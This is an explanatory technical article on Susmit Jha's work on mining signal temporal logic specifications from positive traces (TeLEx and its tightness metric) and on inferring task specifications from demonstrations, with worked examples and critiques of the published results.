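# Susmit Jha's work on learning temporal logic specifications from data

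## Signal temporal logic and the difficulty of learning from positive examples

Susmit Jha is a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California, where he leads a group on neuro-symbolic computing, which tries to join machine learning with logical reasoning. He describes his research as combining formal methods (mathematical techniques for checking that a system behaves as it should), machine learning and control theory to build trustworthy AI and autonomous systems that are correct by design. Part of this work concerns specifications, which are formulas that any recorded run of a system either satisfies or violates. Engineers usually write specifications by hand, but Jha and several co-authors have tried to learn them from recorded runs.

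The main result is TeLEx, a tool and method that Jha published in 2017 with Ashish Tiwari and Natarajan Shankar of SRI, Sanjit Seshia of the University of California, Berkeley, and Tuhin Sahai of United Technologies Research Center. A second line of work infers an agent's task from demonstrations. *TeLEx* learns formulas from examples of acceptable behaviour alone. Having only good examples is a serious handicap, and the reasons are easiest to see once the language of the formulas has been defined.

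### Traces and formulas

A trace is a recorded sequence of time-stamped measurements from a system. Here is a short one from a car starting a turn, which Jha and colleagues use as their running example:

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| Speed | 15 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for statements about when real-valued signals like these cross thresholds. Its smallest formulas compare a measurement with a number, as in "speed ≤ 120". "Not", "and", "or" and "implies" join small formulas into larger ones, and three operators bring in time:

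- G means "always". G[0,60](speed ≤ 120) holds if the speed stays at or below 120 for the next sixty seconds.
- F means "eventually". F[0,6](speed ≤ 8) holds if the speed is down to 8 at some moment in the next six seconds.
- U means "until". (speed ≤ 30) U[0,10] (gap ≥ 20) holds if the gap to the car ahead reaches 20 metres within ten seconds and the car keeps to 30 or less up to that moment.

When G and F have no interval, they apply to the whole trace. The operators can also be nested. For example, G(|angle| ≥ 0.2 ⇒ F[0,6](speed ≤ 8)) requires that whenever the steering angle is at least 0.2 in magnitude, the speed is at most 8 at some point within the next six seconds. Replacing the 8 with an unknown α gives a template, an STL formula with some of its thresholds or time bounds left open. TeLEx fills in those numbers, but the user has to supply everything else.

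### Robustness

A formula either holds on a trace or fails, but it is often useful to know by how much. Robustness is a number that measures this margin, and it is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when the trace violates it. A few rules define the robustness of a whole formula, starting from its smallest parts.

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x(t) − c |
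| x ≤ c | c − x(t) |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| F[a,b] A | the largest value for A between t+a and t+b |
| G[a,b] A | the smallest value for A between t+a and t+b |

For the turning car at time 0, the formula G[0,8](speed ≤ 20) and F[0,8](speed ≤ 10) has robustness 2. The margins below 20 are 5, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and the robustness of the G part is the smallest of these, 5. The margins below 10 are −5, −4, −2, 0 and 2, and the robustness of the F part is the largest of these, 2. Because "and" joins the two parts, the robustness of the whole formula is the smaller of 5 and 2.

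The robustness of 2 means that the car could have gone 1.9 faster throughout and still satisfied the formula. Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*, give the general rule that if a trace satisfies a formula with robustness k, every other trace that stays closer than k to it at every moment also satisfies the formula. A robustness of exactly zero doesn't show whether a formula is satisfied. At speed 8, the formula "speed ≤ 8" is true and its negation is false, but both have robustness zero. Jha and colleagues count zero as satisfied, which is safe for them because TeLEx accepts only templates without negation.

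### Why anyone would mine a specification

People who build control systems often have no formal specification to begin with, so it can be useful to derive one from the system's behaviour. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013), in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, a collaboration between universities and Toyota, give "better fuel-efficiency" and "signal should eventually settle" as examples of industrial requirements in practice. Years of undocumented refinement can also make old controller code opaque to everyone except its first developers. A formula mined from such a system describes what it does now, and engineers can check later versions against it. Bartocci and colleagues list other uses, including finding bugs, generating tests and explaining components that nobody can read directly, such as machine-learned ones.

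Passive methods for mining specifications learn from a fixed set of traces, while active methods can run the system, or a model of it, to get new ones.

Jin and colleagues, again including Seshia, built an active method that runs in a loop. The engineer supplies a template and a simulation model. The program takes a first batch of simulated traces and computes parameter values that make the template as strong as possible while every trace still satisfies it. A search program then varies the model's inputs, such as throttle and brake, and looks for a run with negative robustness. If it finds one, the program adds the new trace to the batch and recomputes the parameters. If it finds none, the loop stops and returns the formula.

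On a model of a four-speed automatic transmission, this produced statements such as "the vehicle stays below 155 mph and the engine below 4,858 rpm" and "the vehicle cannot reach 100 mph in less than 12.2 seconds". Each formula took between 130 and 18,284 simulations. On a much larger model of a diesel engine controller, the same loop exposed a bug, which a designer confirmed.

Failing to find a violation does not prove a formula, because for systems of this kind no algorithm can always decide whether a violation exists. In the transmission model, the loop ended after 130 simulations with one search program, producing the formula that the transmission stays in second gear for at least 1.79 seconds after shifting into it. But another program, which the researchers had tuned to the problem, ran 1,015 simulations and found a case where the transmission left second gear after about a tenth of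 a second.

Each correction loosens the formula, because every trace that the search adds is something the system can do and the formula must admit it. The loop starts with a formula that is too strict and finds the system's true limits by pushing the model towards them.

Jin and colleagues remark that their method could in principle run on tests of a physical system. On a public road, though, it would be too dangerous. If the candidate formula is that the car always keeps five metres from pedestrians, the next step of the loop is to try hard to make the car come closer. Jha and colleagues start from this problem. For an autonomous car already in use, there are no recordings of the trajectories it would never execute, and no easy way to design safe experiments that would provoke a violation. That leaves only a log of ordinary driving, in which every trace is a positive example, meaning that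 the learned formula must satisfy it.

### What good examples leave open

Every possible trace satisfies the formula "true", so any set of positive examples fits it. Any set of positive examples from a car also fits "the car never exceeds the speed of light", which Jin and colleagues give as an example of a requirement too weak to be worth mining. A learner with negative examples could reject such formulas because they admit the bad traces along with the good. With only positive examples, the data contain no evidence against a weak formula. Learning a formula so weak that it admits behaviour it should exclude is called over-generalisation.

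Maximising robustness, the seemingly obvious approach, makes the problem worse because it favours looser formulas. Suppose the lowest value of x anywhere in the data is 3. Then G(x > 0) has robustness 3 and G(x > −100) has robustness 103, so an optimiser that maximises robustness prefers the second, and would prefer a bound of −1,000 to either. The same problem arises in the turning-car example. For the template |angle| ≥ 0.2 ⇒ F[0,6](speed ≤ α), Jha and colleagues report a robustness of 0 when α is 8, 2 when α is 10 and 992 when α is 1,000. (The paper gives these as values at time 0, but they are the values at second 2, when the turn begins.) The formula with α = 8 best describes what the car did, but it scores lowest. TeLEx therefore replaces robustness with a tightness metric, a score meant to be highest when a formula only just holds.

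E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit* gives the classic negative result on learning from positive examples alone. Gold's "language" is a set of strings, which corresponds here to the set of traces that satisfy a formula. The learner sees strings from an unknown language one at a time, in an arbitrary order that eventually includes every string in the language, and guesses the language after each one. According to Gold's abstract, as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a class of languages is learnable if there is an algorithm whose guesses, for any language in the class, are eventually all the same and correct.

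Gold proved that no algorithm can do this for a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. The argument is short. Show the learner the first string of the infinite language over and over. The set containing just that string is in the class, so a successful learner must at some point guess it. Now mix in a second string until the guess becomes the set of those two, then a third, and so on. Continued forever, this procedure presents every string of the infinite language, and the learner never stops changing its guess. It has failed on that language. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, point out that the limit applies to finite automata and to linear temporal logic over finite traces. (Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is the older relative of STL. It deals in events that are true or false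 at each step and ignores clock time.)

Jha and colleagues summarise the theorem too broadly, as if a single infinite language were enough to make a class unlearnable from positive examples. The difference matters for TeLEx. Suppose signals have whole-number values and the only template is G(x ≥ α). Each α gives an infinite set of traces, but a learner can still succeed by always guessing the lowest value seen so far, because a trace that reaches α eventually appears and the guess is right from then on. A template helps by removing most of the competing formulas, but the learner still can't tell when that trace has arrived, and a finite driving log may never contain it.

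Other results are more favorable than Gold's because they assume something about how the examples are generated. James Horning considered stochastic context-free grammars, in which each rule for building a string has a probability, and assumed that the examples are random samples from the unknown grammar. Under that assumption, a learner converges to the correct grammar with probability one. Dana Angluin extended the result to formal languages in general, provided that the positive examples come from a probability distribution associated with the language. Random sampling helps because if a looser grammar were the true one, the extra strings it allows should occasionally appear, so a long run of examples without them is evidence against it.

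A driving log may not meet that condition, because its traces come only from the roads, weather and traffic the cars happened to encounter. If a fleet has never driven on ice, the absence of skids from its log is little evidence of how the cars behave on ice.

### Later answers, and what they still need

Roy and colleagues address the problem for LTL by placing two conditions on the learned formula. Its size, counted in distinct subformulas, must not exceed a limit the user sets, and no other formula within that limit that fits all the examples may be strictly stronger. If a driver brakes at every step of every trace, then "true", "eventually brakes" and "always brakes" all fit, but the second condition rules out "true" and "eventually brakes" because "always brakes" is stronger. The size limit prevents the opposite failure, a long formula that lists the observed traces and forbids everything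 else. Often several formulas meet both conditions and none implies another. The algorithm then returns one of them, and nothing in the data makes it a better choice than the others.

Their algorithms use a kind of negative example that no system has to produce. When two candidate formulas disagree, the program computes an artificial sequence that satisfies one and violates the other, and uses it to guide the search. This avoids the safety problem completely, but it cannot provide information about what the system is able to do, which the active loop got from simulation.

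To test their algorithms, Roy and colleagues generated 10,000 positive sequences from each of twelve common LTL patterns and tried to recover the patterns. The faster algorithm found a formula at least as specific as the true pattern in five of the twelve cases, and the slower one in three. In the remaining cases, the learned formula over-generalised even with this much data, allowing some sequence that the true pattern rules out. Two practical limits partly explain this. The maximum formula size was ten, and at least one of the target patterns is larger than that. The faster algorithm also looked only eight steps ahead when it compared formulas, so it no longer guaranteed the strongest one. The formulas learned from recordings of a simulated drone were at least readable. One amounts to "a change in yaw angle is always accompanied by a change in roll angle".

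TeLEx takes the structure of the formula as given and searches for the thresholds. Roy and colleagues instead search for the structure, but their traces consist of yes-or-no features such as "low battery", so someone has already chosen the thresholds. They also describe TeLEx as assuming that the observed system optimises some cost function. That seems mistaken, since TeLEx optimises the fit between formula and traces and assumes nothing about the system's objective.

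Learning from positive examples alone is still uncommon. In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) compare methods for learning LTL in a table of twelve entries, and only two, Roy and colleagues' method and one by Glen Chou and colleagues, need no negative examples. Neider and Roy consider the others hard to extend because the problem is ill-posed: the smallest formula that fits any set of positive examples is "true". They report that most research on STL still fixes the structure of the formula or looks only for its time intervals.

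Newer work depends less on templates but still needs bad examples. In *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics*, Ho, Krishna and Madnani (2026) learn formulas of any shape in a logic that adds whole-number time bounds to LTL. Their method looks for a good trace and a bad trace with the same events in the same order. In one of their examples, a scheduler finishes a task 3.5 time units after releasing it in the good trace and 12.5 units after in the bad one. The method takes a whole number between those delays, turns "finished within that time" into a new yes-or-no feature, and passes it to an existing LTL learner. In a test on a model of a railway-crossing controller, the method learned from 25 to 100 traces of each kind. When it kept all the features it had found, its formulas correctly classified between 77 and 94 per cent of 10,000 unseen traces.

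Without bad traces, the method has no boundary to find. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that failures are hard to observe in safety-critical systems, and they plan a version that learns from positive traces alone. It would set the time bounds with tightness metrics and choose the formula's structure as Roy and colleagues do, by preferring the strongest small formula.

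## How TeLEx finds a tight formula

A TeLEx user writes the template as a line of text and gives each unknown parameter a range to search. Jha and colleagues' documentation for the tool gives the example `G[0,9] ({ x1 - x2 } < a? -2;8 )`. Here TeLEx looks for a value of a between −2 and 8 such that x1 − x2 stays below a from time 0 to time 9. Time bounds can be unknown too, as in `G[0,5] F[a? 0;3, b? 0;5] (x1 > 2)`.

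Usually many values make the formula true. The best candidates lie on the edge of the region of such values, where any further tightening makes the formula false, but the edge may hold many candidates. In the turning-car trace, the steering angle first reaches 0.2 at second 2, and from then on the recorded speeds are 14, 12, 10 and 8. It is equally true that the car slows to 12 within two seconds, to 10 within four and to 8 within six. TeLEx uses a score to choose among the candidates, while earlier methods, as Bartocci and colleagues point out, compute or approximate the whole region and leave the engineer to pick a point on its edge.

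### What counts as tight

A formula is ε-tight on a set of traces if every trace satisfies it, but changing each of its parameters by at most ε can make at least one trace violate it. On the four speeds above, G(speed ≤ 14) is ε-tight for every positive ε, because any limit below 14 fails. G(speed ≤ 20) is ε-tight only for ε above 6.

One tight parameter is enough to meet this definition. For example, the template G(speed ≤ p1 and speed ≥ p2) counts as tight with p1 = 14 and p2 = −1,000, because lowering p1 slightly makes the formula fail, even though the lower bound is absurd. Requiring each parameter to be tight separately would mean minimising one quantity per parameter, but Jha and colleagues wanted a single number to optimise.

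Minimising the absolute value of robustness favours tight formulas, since a formula that only just holds has robustness near zero, but it creates two problems for numerical search. For F(speed ≤ α) on the four speeds, this means minimising |α − 8|. The minimum is correctly at α = 8, but the slope jumps there from −1 to +1, which is awkward for search methods that rely on the slope. Numerical searches also stop close to an optimum and seldom exactly on it. Values of 7.99 and 8.01 are equally close to 8, but the trace violates the formula with 7.99.

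### The tightness metric

An ideal score would be negative when the formula fails, jump to a high value where it first holds, and drop back as it becomes looser. Jha and colleagues approximate this shape with a smooth curve, which they call the peak function:

P(r) = 1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

Here r is the robustness of a single comparison such as "speed ≤ α", and β is a number of at least 1 that the user can adjust. For a speed of 8 and β = 10, the curve gives these scores:

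| α | Robustness r | P(r) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | −0.5 | −1.64 |
| 7.99 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8.24 | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 992 | 0.001 |

The peak lies a little to the safe side of the boundary. A larger β moves it closer to the boundary, from about 1.1 at β = 1 to 0.24 at β = 10 and 0.05 at β = 100. The peak also becomes taller and narrower, which makes the optimisation less stable.

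The rules for building up the score of a whole formula resemble those for robustness, with extra factors for the time intervals:

| Formula | Tightness score |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c, x ≤ c | P(r) |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| F[a,b] A | C times the largest score for A in the interval |
| G[a,b] A | E times the smallest score for A in the interval |

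The factors are C = 2/(1 + e^(γ(b−a+1))) for "eventually" and E = 2/(1 + e^(−γ(b−a+1))) for "always", where γ is zero or more. A longer interval makes an "eventually" formula weaker and an "always" formula stronger, so C shrinks and E rises as the interval grows. With γ = 0.1, a six-unit interval gives C = 0.66 and E = 1.34, and a sixty-unit interval gives C = 0.004 and E almost 2. With γ = 0, both factors are 1 and interval length has no direct effect. "Until" also uses E, though Jha and colleagues allow C instead for users who prefer short intervals.

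They prove that the score is zero or positive exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. This holds because P always has the same sign as r, the factors C and E are always positive, and scores are combined by taking the largest or smallest, just as robustness values are. A search that ends on a positive score has therefore found a formula that fits the data, which minimising absolute robustness could not ensure.

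With several traces, TeLEx maximises the lowest score that any of them receives. Another theorem shows that if this score is not negative, the learned formula is ε-tight for any ε greater than its robustness on the worst trace. This guarantee is weaker than it seems. When every threshold in a formula is free, it holds for any formula that fits the data, because tightening all the thresholds by more than the robustness always breaks the formula. How tight the learned formula is therefore depends on how small a robustness the search reaches.

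TeLEx searches with an off-the-shelf quasi-Newton algorithm, which computes the direction of each step from the slope of the score and an estimate of how that slope is changing.

### The turning car, scored

Jha and colleagues give this example but don't compute its scores. The scores below come from applying the published definition of the metric to the four speeds, with β = 10 and γ = 0 unless stated otherwise.

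The metric penalises the absurd lower bound. G(speed ≤ p1 and speed ≥ p2) scores 0.16 with p1 = 14.02 and p2 = 7.98. Changing p2 to −1,000 lowers the score to 0.001, because "and" takes the smaller of the two scores and a comparison satisfied by a huge margin scores almost nothing. In this case, the metric is stricter than the definition of ε-tightness it is meant to implement.

The result is worse for F(speed ≤ α). The value α = 8.24 correctly gets the top score of 2.24, but so do 10.24, 12.24 and 14.24. This happens because the rule for F takes the highest score in the interval, and each recorded speed scores highest when α is 0.24 above it. At α = 10.24, the speed of 10 scores 2.24. The later speed of 8 shows that this bound is loose, but it scores only 0.34, so it doesn't affect the result.

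Raising β moves all four peaks closer to the recorded speeds and leaves them tied. This conflicts with a lemma in the 2017 paper that, for a single trace, a suitable choice of β and γ can make the gap between the learned formula and a tight one arbitrarily small. F(speed ≤ 14.24) maximises the score with a robustness of 6.24, and no β brings that robustness below 6. The published proof sketch has three cases, none of which covers an operator with fixed time bounds and an unknown threshold inside it.

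With more data, the wrong answer can score higher than the right one instead of tying with it. Suppose a second car slows through 14, 12, 10 and 9. The tightest formula that fits both cars is F(speed ≤ 9), and the best score near that threshold is about 0.60, at α = 9.05. But both cars pass through 10, so α = 10.24 scores much higher, at 2.24 for each car.

This happens because TeLEx applies P to each comparison separately. If TeLEx instead applied P once, to the robustness of the whole formula, F(speed ≤ α) would have a single peak at 8.24. This would also allow the lower bound of −1,000 again, because the robustness of an "and" depends only on the closer of the two bounds.

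The program may behave better than the published definition. Its documentation doesn't describe how the code computes the score, and the abstract of Jha and colleagues' 2019 paper extending the method describes the metric in the same terms as before. But the one "eventually" formula in their driving experiments had a robustness of only 0.002.

For G(speed ≤ α), the metric gives a sensible answer of 14.02, but it is no longer smooth. Below 14.02, the speed of 14 has the lowest score, which climbs steeply as α rises. Above 14.02, the speed of 8 has the lowest score, which slowly falls. The optimum is the corner where the two curves cross. The definition smooths only the comparisons and keeps the ordinary maximum and minimum everywhere else, although Bartocci and colleagues describe the temporal operators as smooth too.

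The speeds also limit this formula's total to 0.16, however well the rest of it fits. If we add the condition |angle| ≥ p, any p from −5.6 to 0.18 gives the same total, although the angle only varies between 0.2 and 0.4 in these samples. Ordinary robustness has a related weakness when signals use different units. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (Grover, Gupta and Křetínský, 2026) describes a formula that combines a distance in millimetres with a temperature, where being two centimetres too close to a wall outweighs a ten-degree drop. Rescaling the signals helps, but requires knowing the right scales.

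Maximizing the metric can also produce an "always" interval that is shorter than the data allow. Jha and colleagues argue that the factor E stretches an unknown interval as far as the data allow, but E can at most double a score, and a longer interval can include samples that score far less. For example, G[0,p](speed ≤ 14.24) holds for the full six seconds, but the score is highest at p = 2, where the only speed in the interval is 14 and the score is at least 2.24. Extending the interval to six seconds leaves a score below 0.5 for any γ.

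TeLEx can choose equally unhelpful values when both the time bound and the threshold of an "eventually" formula are unknown. For F[0,T](speed ≤ α) with any positive γ, it selects the shortest interval the template allows, with α = 14.24. That amounts to saying the car is already doing less than 14.24 when the turn begins. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that several solutions can be tight in different ways, and they list as future work a way for users to say which parameters to tighten first.

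### Tests of the search

Jha and colleagues tested the method against a known answer using the signal x(t) = t sin(t²), which swings faster and wider over time. Their templates give each one-second interval its own upper and lower bound on x. The smallest template covers one second and has 2 parameters, and the largest covers twelve seconds and has 24. They ran each of the twelve templates ten times because the numerical search doesn't always give the same result.

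The learned formulas had robustness between 0.02 and 0.12. For comparison, the researchers ran differential evolution, a search method that recombines a population of candidate solutions and needs no slopes. When it finished, it found formulas with robustness between 0.06 and 0.35. The quasi-Newton search was 30 to 100 times faster, and differential evolution did not finish within an hour when there were more than 18 parameters.

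Jha and colleagues credit the speed-up to the smoothness of their metric. But the experiment compares two search methods, and a population-based method would probably be slower on most problems of this size. Running the quasi-Newton search on absolute robustness as well would have tested their explanation more directly.

Low robustness also doesn't show that most of the 24 bounds are tight, since it measures only the closest one. The researchers plotted the bounds for the largest template and report that they were tight, but the published metric doesn't require this. In the last second the signal covers a range of nearly 24, which limits the whole formula's score to about 0.04. In the first second the signal only moves between 0 and 0.84, and the upper bound there could be more than 20 too high without lowering the score. Something in the search or the code seems to have made the bounds tighter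 than the metric requires.

Grover and colleagues independently tested TeLEx on 20 paths of a robot passing an obstacle in a corridor, ten on each side, each 24 time steps long. With a template that bounds x for the whole run, TeLEx returned −0.35 < x < 3.16. When they added y to the template, it returned the same bounds for x and −1.35 < y < 1.27. All the paths satisfy both formulas, and the bounds look tight when plotted. But a box that contains paths on both sides of an obstacle also contains the obstacle, so the second formula permits a collision. The template allowed only one box, so no choice of bounds could have prevented this.

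They then asked for two boxes, one for the early part of each path and one for the later part, and let TeLEx choose when the first period ended and the second began. TeLEx returned a formula that none of the 20 paths satisfies. It requires x < 1.69 up to step 18 and x > 2.16 from step 15, and x cannot meet both conditions between steps 15 and 18. Ending the first period at step 12 and starting the second at step 20 would have worked with the same boxes, and both values were within the permitted ranges.

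The theorem on signs implies that the impossible formula has a negative score and the workable one does not, so the impossible one cannot maximize the published metric. Either the search stopped short of the maximum or the code computes a different metric. Grover and colleagues don't diagnose the failure, but unknown time bounds are a likely cause. TeLEx treats a signal as constant between samples, so moving a time bound changes only C or E until the interval gains or loses a sample. The score can then jump, which the slope doesn't predict. In this case, both time bounds ended at the limits that make the two periods as long as possible. A user can at least catch such a failure by checking the finished formula against the traces.

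### Learning the structure as well

The 2019 version can also build the formula's structure. The user supplies candidate comparisons with open thresholds, such as "speed ≤ k", in place of a full template. As Bartocci and colleagues describe it, the program starts with every formula of the form F p, G p or p U q, where p and q are candidate comparisons and the time intervals are unknown, and then repeats these steps:

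1. Fit the unknown numbers in every formula with the tightness metric.
2. Filter the formulas by their robustness on the traces. Early rounds keep a varied set, including some formulas that the traces violate, and later rounds increasingly keep only those that hold tightly.
3. Stop if one formula is left, and return it. If none is left, report failure.
4. Otherwise, build larger formulas by putting the existing ones inside another F, G or U, or by joining them with "or", and start again.

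Some violated formulas are worth keeping early on because they may be useful parts of a larger one. For example, G(speed ≤ 8) fails on the turning car, but wrapping it in F gives "the speed eventually drops to 8 or below and stays there for a while", which could hold. Joining formulas with "or" can also produce conditional rules, since "if the car is turning, it slows down" means the same as "the car is not turning, or it slows down".

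The filter also keeps the search manageable. Ten candidate comparisons produce 120 starting formulas, and each needs its own numerical optimisation. Without the filter, joining them in pairs would add thousands more in the next round.

However, robustness is a weak guide to which structure is best, because almost any structure with a free threshold can be adjusted until it only just holds. On the turning car, G(speed ≤ 14), F(speed ≤ 8) and G(speed ≥ 8) all have a robustness of zero, yet they describe different things. Roy and colleagues' rule of preferring the logically stronger formula would not settle the choice between the first two either, because neither implies the other. Which formula is kept depends on the filter's heuristic and the comparisons the user supplied.

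## Inferring a task specification from demonstrations

TeLEx has no good way to choose between formulas of different structure, and it only works if every trace is acceptable. Jha's second line of work deals with both problems, but for a different kind of data. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2018) describes how to infer a specification from the behavior of an agent that is trying to carry out a task but may fail through its own mistakes or bad luck. Tiwari and Seshia, who had worked on TeLEx, were also coauthors.

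The example is a robot that moves north, south, east or west on a grid of coloured tiles. It has to reach a yellow tile, where it recharges, without touching a red one, which is lava. If it steps on a blue tile (water), it must step on a brown one (a drying tile) before going to yellow. Every complete run either meets these conditions or doesn't, but the robot's current position isn't enough to tell which, because it may enter a yellow tile only if it is dry.

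### Why not a numerical reward

The usual way to learn a goal from demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for numerical rewards that would make the observed behaviour close to optimal. These rewards normally depend only on the current state, so they can't express the drying rule. Adding the robot's history to the state would solve that, but the number of states would grow exponentially with the length of the history, and the relevant parts of the history aren't known in advance.

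An agent that adds up rewards can also behave unpredictably. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learned rewards for the simpler task "recharge and avoid lava" and used a discount factor of 0.69, so each step of delay cut the value of a reward by 31 per cent. An agent maximising the total reward avoided the lava and recharged. When the researchers removed one charging tile and kept the same rewards, the route with the highest total ran through the lava.

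For example, suppose that charging is worth 10, touching lava is worth −2, and the run ends when the robot charges.

| Route | Steps to charger | Lava | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a nearby charger | 3 | none | 3.29 |
| To a distant charger, through lava | 4 | at step 2 | 1.31 |
| To a distant charger, around the lava | 8 | none | 0.51 |

The robot takes the safe route when the nearby charger is present. If the charger is removed, the robot takes the shortcut through the lava, because four more steps of delay would reduce its reward more than the lava does. A larger lava penalty would fix the problem on this map, but someone would have to notice it first, and the next map may need a different penalty.

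A yes-or-no specification such as "recharge and avoid lava" is true only if both parts are true, so a run through lava fails however quickly the robot charges. The drawback is that all failures count the same. Some goals, such as "run as fast as possible", also have no direct yes-or-no form, although Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest that "win the race" would often produce the same behaviour.

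### Scoring a candidate

The learner starts with the demonstrations, a finite pool of candidate specifications, and a model of the environment that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. It looks for the most probable candidate given the demonstrations. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the candidate's prior and on its likelihood, which is how probable the demonstrations would be if the demonstrator were trying to satisfy it. The prior is zero for any candidate that the demonstrator satisfies less often than random action would, and equal for all the others.

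The likelihood requires an assumption about how an agent with a goal behaves. Let p be the share of runs in which the agent satisfies a candidate, and q the share in which uniformly random actions would. Many patterns of behaviour have success rate p. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one that adds the fewest assumptions, which here is the one closest to random behaviour. Each trace's probability is its probability under random action, multiplied by p/q if the trace satisfies the candidate and by (1−p)/(1−q) if it doesn't. The successful traces then have total probability p, and their proportions relative to one another are unchanged.

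If k of n demonstrations satisfy the candidate, the logarithm of the likelihood is a constant plus k ln(p/q) + (n−k) ln((1−p)/(1−q)). The constant is the same for every candidate. Nobody knows the agent's true success rate, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimate p as k/n, which gives this score:

n × [p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q))]

The part in brackets is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares two biased coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. It is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. It is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. A candidate and its negation always get the same score, so the prior has to exclude whichever one the demonstrator satisfies less often than chance.

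These are the scores of four candidates for ten demonstrations:

| Candidate | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random runs that satisfy it | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 10% | 17.6 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 50% | 6.9 |
| "true" | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0 |
| "exactly one of these ten traces" | 10 of 10 | 1 in 100 million | 184 |

Candidate A beats B even though one demonstration violates A. The data are about 42,000 times more likely under A than under B, a gap of 10.6 nats. TeLEx would reject A because of that one demonstration.

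To avoid trivial formulas, TeLEx's tightness metric penalises slack in a formula's numbers, whereas this score penalises formulas that aimless behaviour would satisfy. "True" has no numbers to tighten, so TeLEx relies on the user's template to exclude it, but this score gives it exactly zero. The score can also distinguish between formulas that are equally tight, such as G(speed ≤ 14) and F(speed ≤ 8) for the turning car. It usually favours tight thresholds too, because a stricter threshold that fits the same demonstrations is harder to satisfy by accident.

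However, TeLEx needs only traces, while q requires a model of the environment and a sensible notion of random action. A car with random steering would leave the road within seconds, so almost any regularity in competent driving would look deliberate. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) look for constraints such as speed limits using a more demanding comparison, an agent that already pursues a known reward. They choose the constraint that rules out as much of this agent's expected behaviour as possible without ruling out any demonstration, so a single demonstration that breaks the real constraint prevents the method from finding it.

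The last row of the table shows overfitting, the opposite of over-generalisation. In the doctoral thesis *Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022) notes that the likelihood alone overfits because, among specifications that fit the same demonstrations, the narrowest scores highest. Suppose all ten demonstrations happen to pass an obstacle on the left, as would half of the random runs that satisfy B. Adding "pass on the left" to B then raises its score by 6.9 nats. The 2018 method can avoid such formulas only if they are left out of the pool.

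### The grid-world experiment

Checking how many demonstrations satisfy a candidate is quick, but computing q means adding up the probabilities of a huge number of possible runs, so the search skips this step where it can. If one candidate implies another and both fit the same demonstrations, the stronger one has the lower q and scores at least as well. The program therefore orders the pool from "false", the strongest formula, to "true", the weakest, and checks the candidates in that order. It skips any candidate that fits no more demonstrations than one of its immediate predecessors, computes q for the rest and keeps the one with the best score.

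In the experiment, the robot already has the specification "recharge and avoid lava", and a human gives five demonstrations to teach it the drying rule. The pool joins the known task with each formula from a small grammar over the four colours. This gives 930 candidates after the removal of those that can never hold, including oddities such as "the robot should be wet before entering lava". The search returned this additional rule:

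H((yellow and P blue) ⇒ (not blue S brown))

H means "at every step so far", P means "at some step so far" and S means "since". The formula expresses exactly the missing rule, that whenever the robot is on yellow and has ever been in water, it must not have touched water since it was last on a drying tile. The search computed q for 172 candidates in about 95 seconds, roughly 5.5 times faster than scoring the whole pool.

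The test was narrow because the researchers designed the pool of candidates, the pool contained the right answer, and the robot already had part of the task. *Inferring and Conveying Intentionality* (Jha and Rushby, 2019) describes the same demonstrations as meeting both requirements, so the experiment didn't test whether the method tolerates failures. When every demonstration satisfies a candidate, its score is −n ln q. The method therefore picked, from the candidates that fit all five demonstrations, the one that random action was least likely to satisfy. It found the right rule because the pool contained no other fitting formula that was harder to satisfy by chance.

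### Conveying an intention

In a paper for a symposium on conscious AI, Jha and Rushby, both at SRI, conjecture that consciousness is necessary for shared intentionality, the human ability to work together on common goals and plans. Their technical proposal, which doesn't depend on this conjecture, turns the inference method into an exchange between two agents, Alice and Bob. After watching Bob, Alice looks for specifications that are almost as probable as her best guess. If she finds one, she acts it out. Bob runs the same inference on her behaviour to see what she has concluded, then gives further demonstrations to correct her.

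Jha and Rushby measure how close two specifications are by the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which is the difference between their scores. For candidates A and B above, this is 10.6 nats. Their printed formula leaves out the number of demonstrations, so it would give 1.06 however many demonstrations Bob gives at the same success rates.

In their illustration, Bob's first demonstrations never touch water or drying tiles, and Alice infers "recharge and avoid lava". She considers "recharge, avoid lava and visit water" a close rival and acts it out by charging while wet, and Bob then supplies the missing demonstrations. But their own score doesn't support this account, because it gives the rival probability zero when none of Bob's first demonstrations visits water. The pool of 930 also contains "recharge, avoid lava and never touch water", which fits all of those demonstrations.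 Random actions satisfy this formula less often, so it scores higher than the one Alice is meant to infer. Alice could still learn from the exchange, but she would start with a rule that is too strict.

Jha and Rushby assume that both agents use the same inference mechanism, and they leave the case of agents with different background knowledge to later work. Their approach also covers only behaviour that can be recorded as a trace over time and intentions that temporal logic can express. They note that tasks such as proving theorems and writing a mystery novel don't easily fit.

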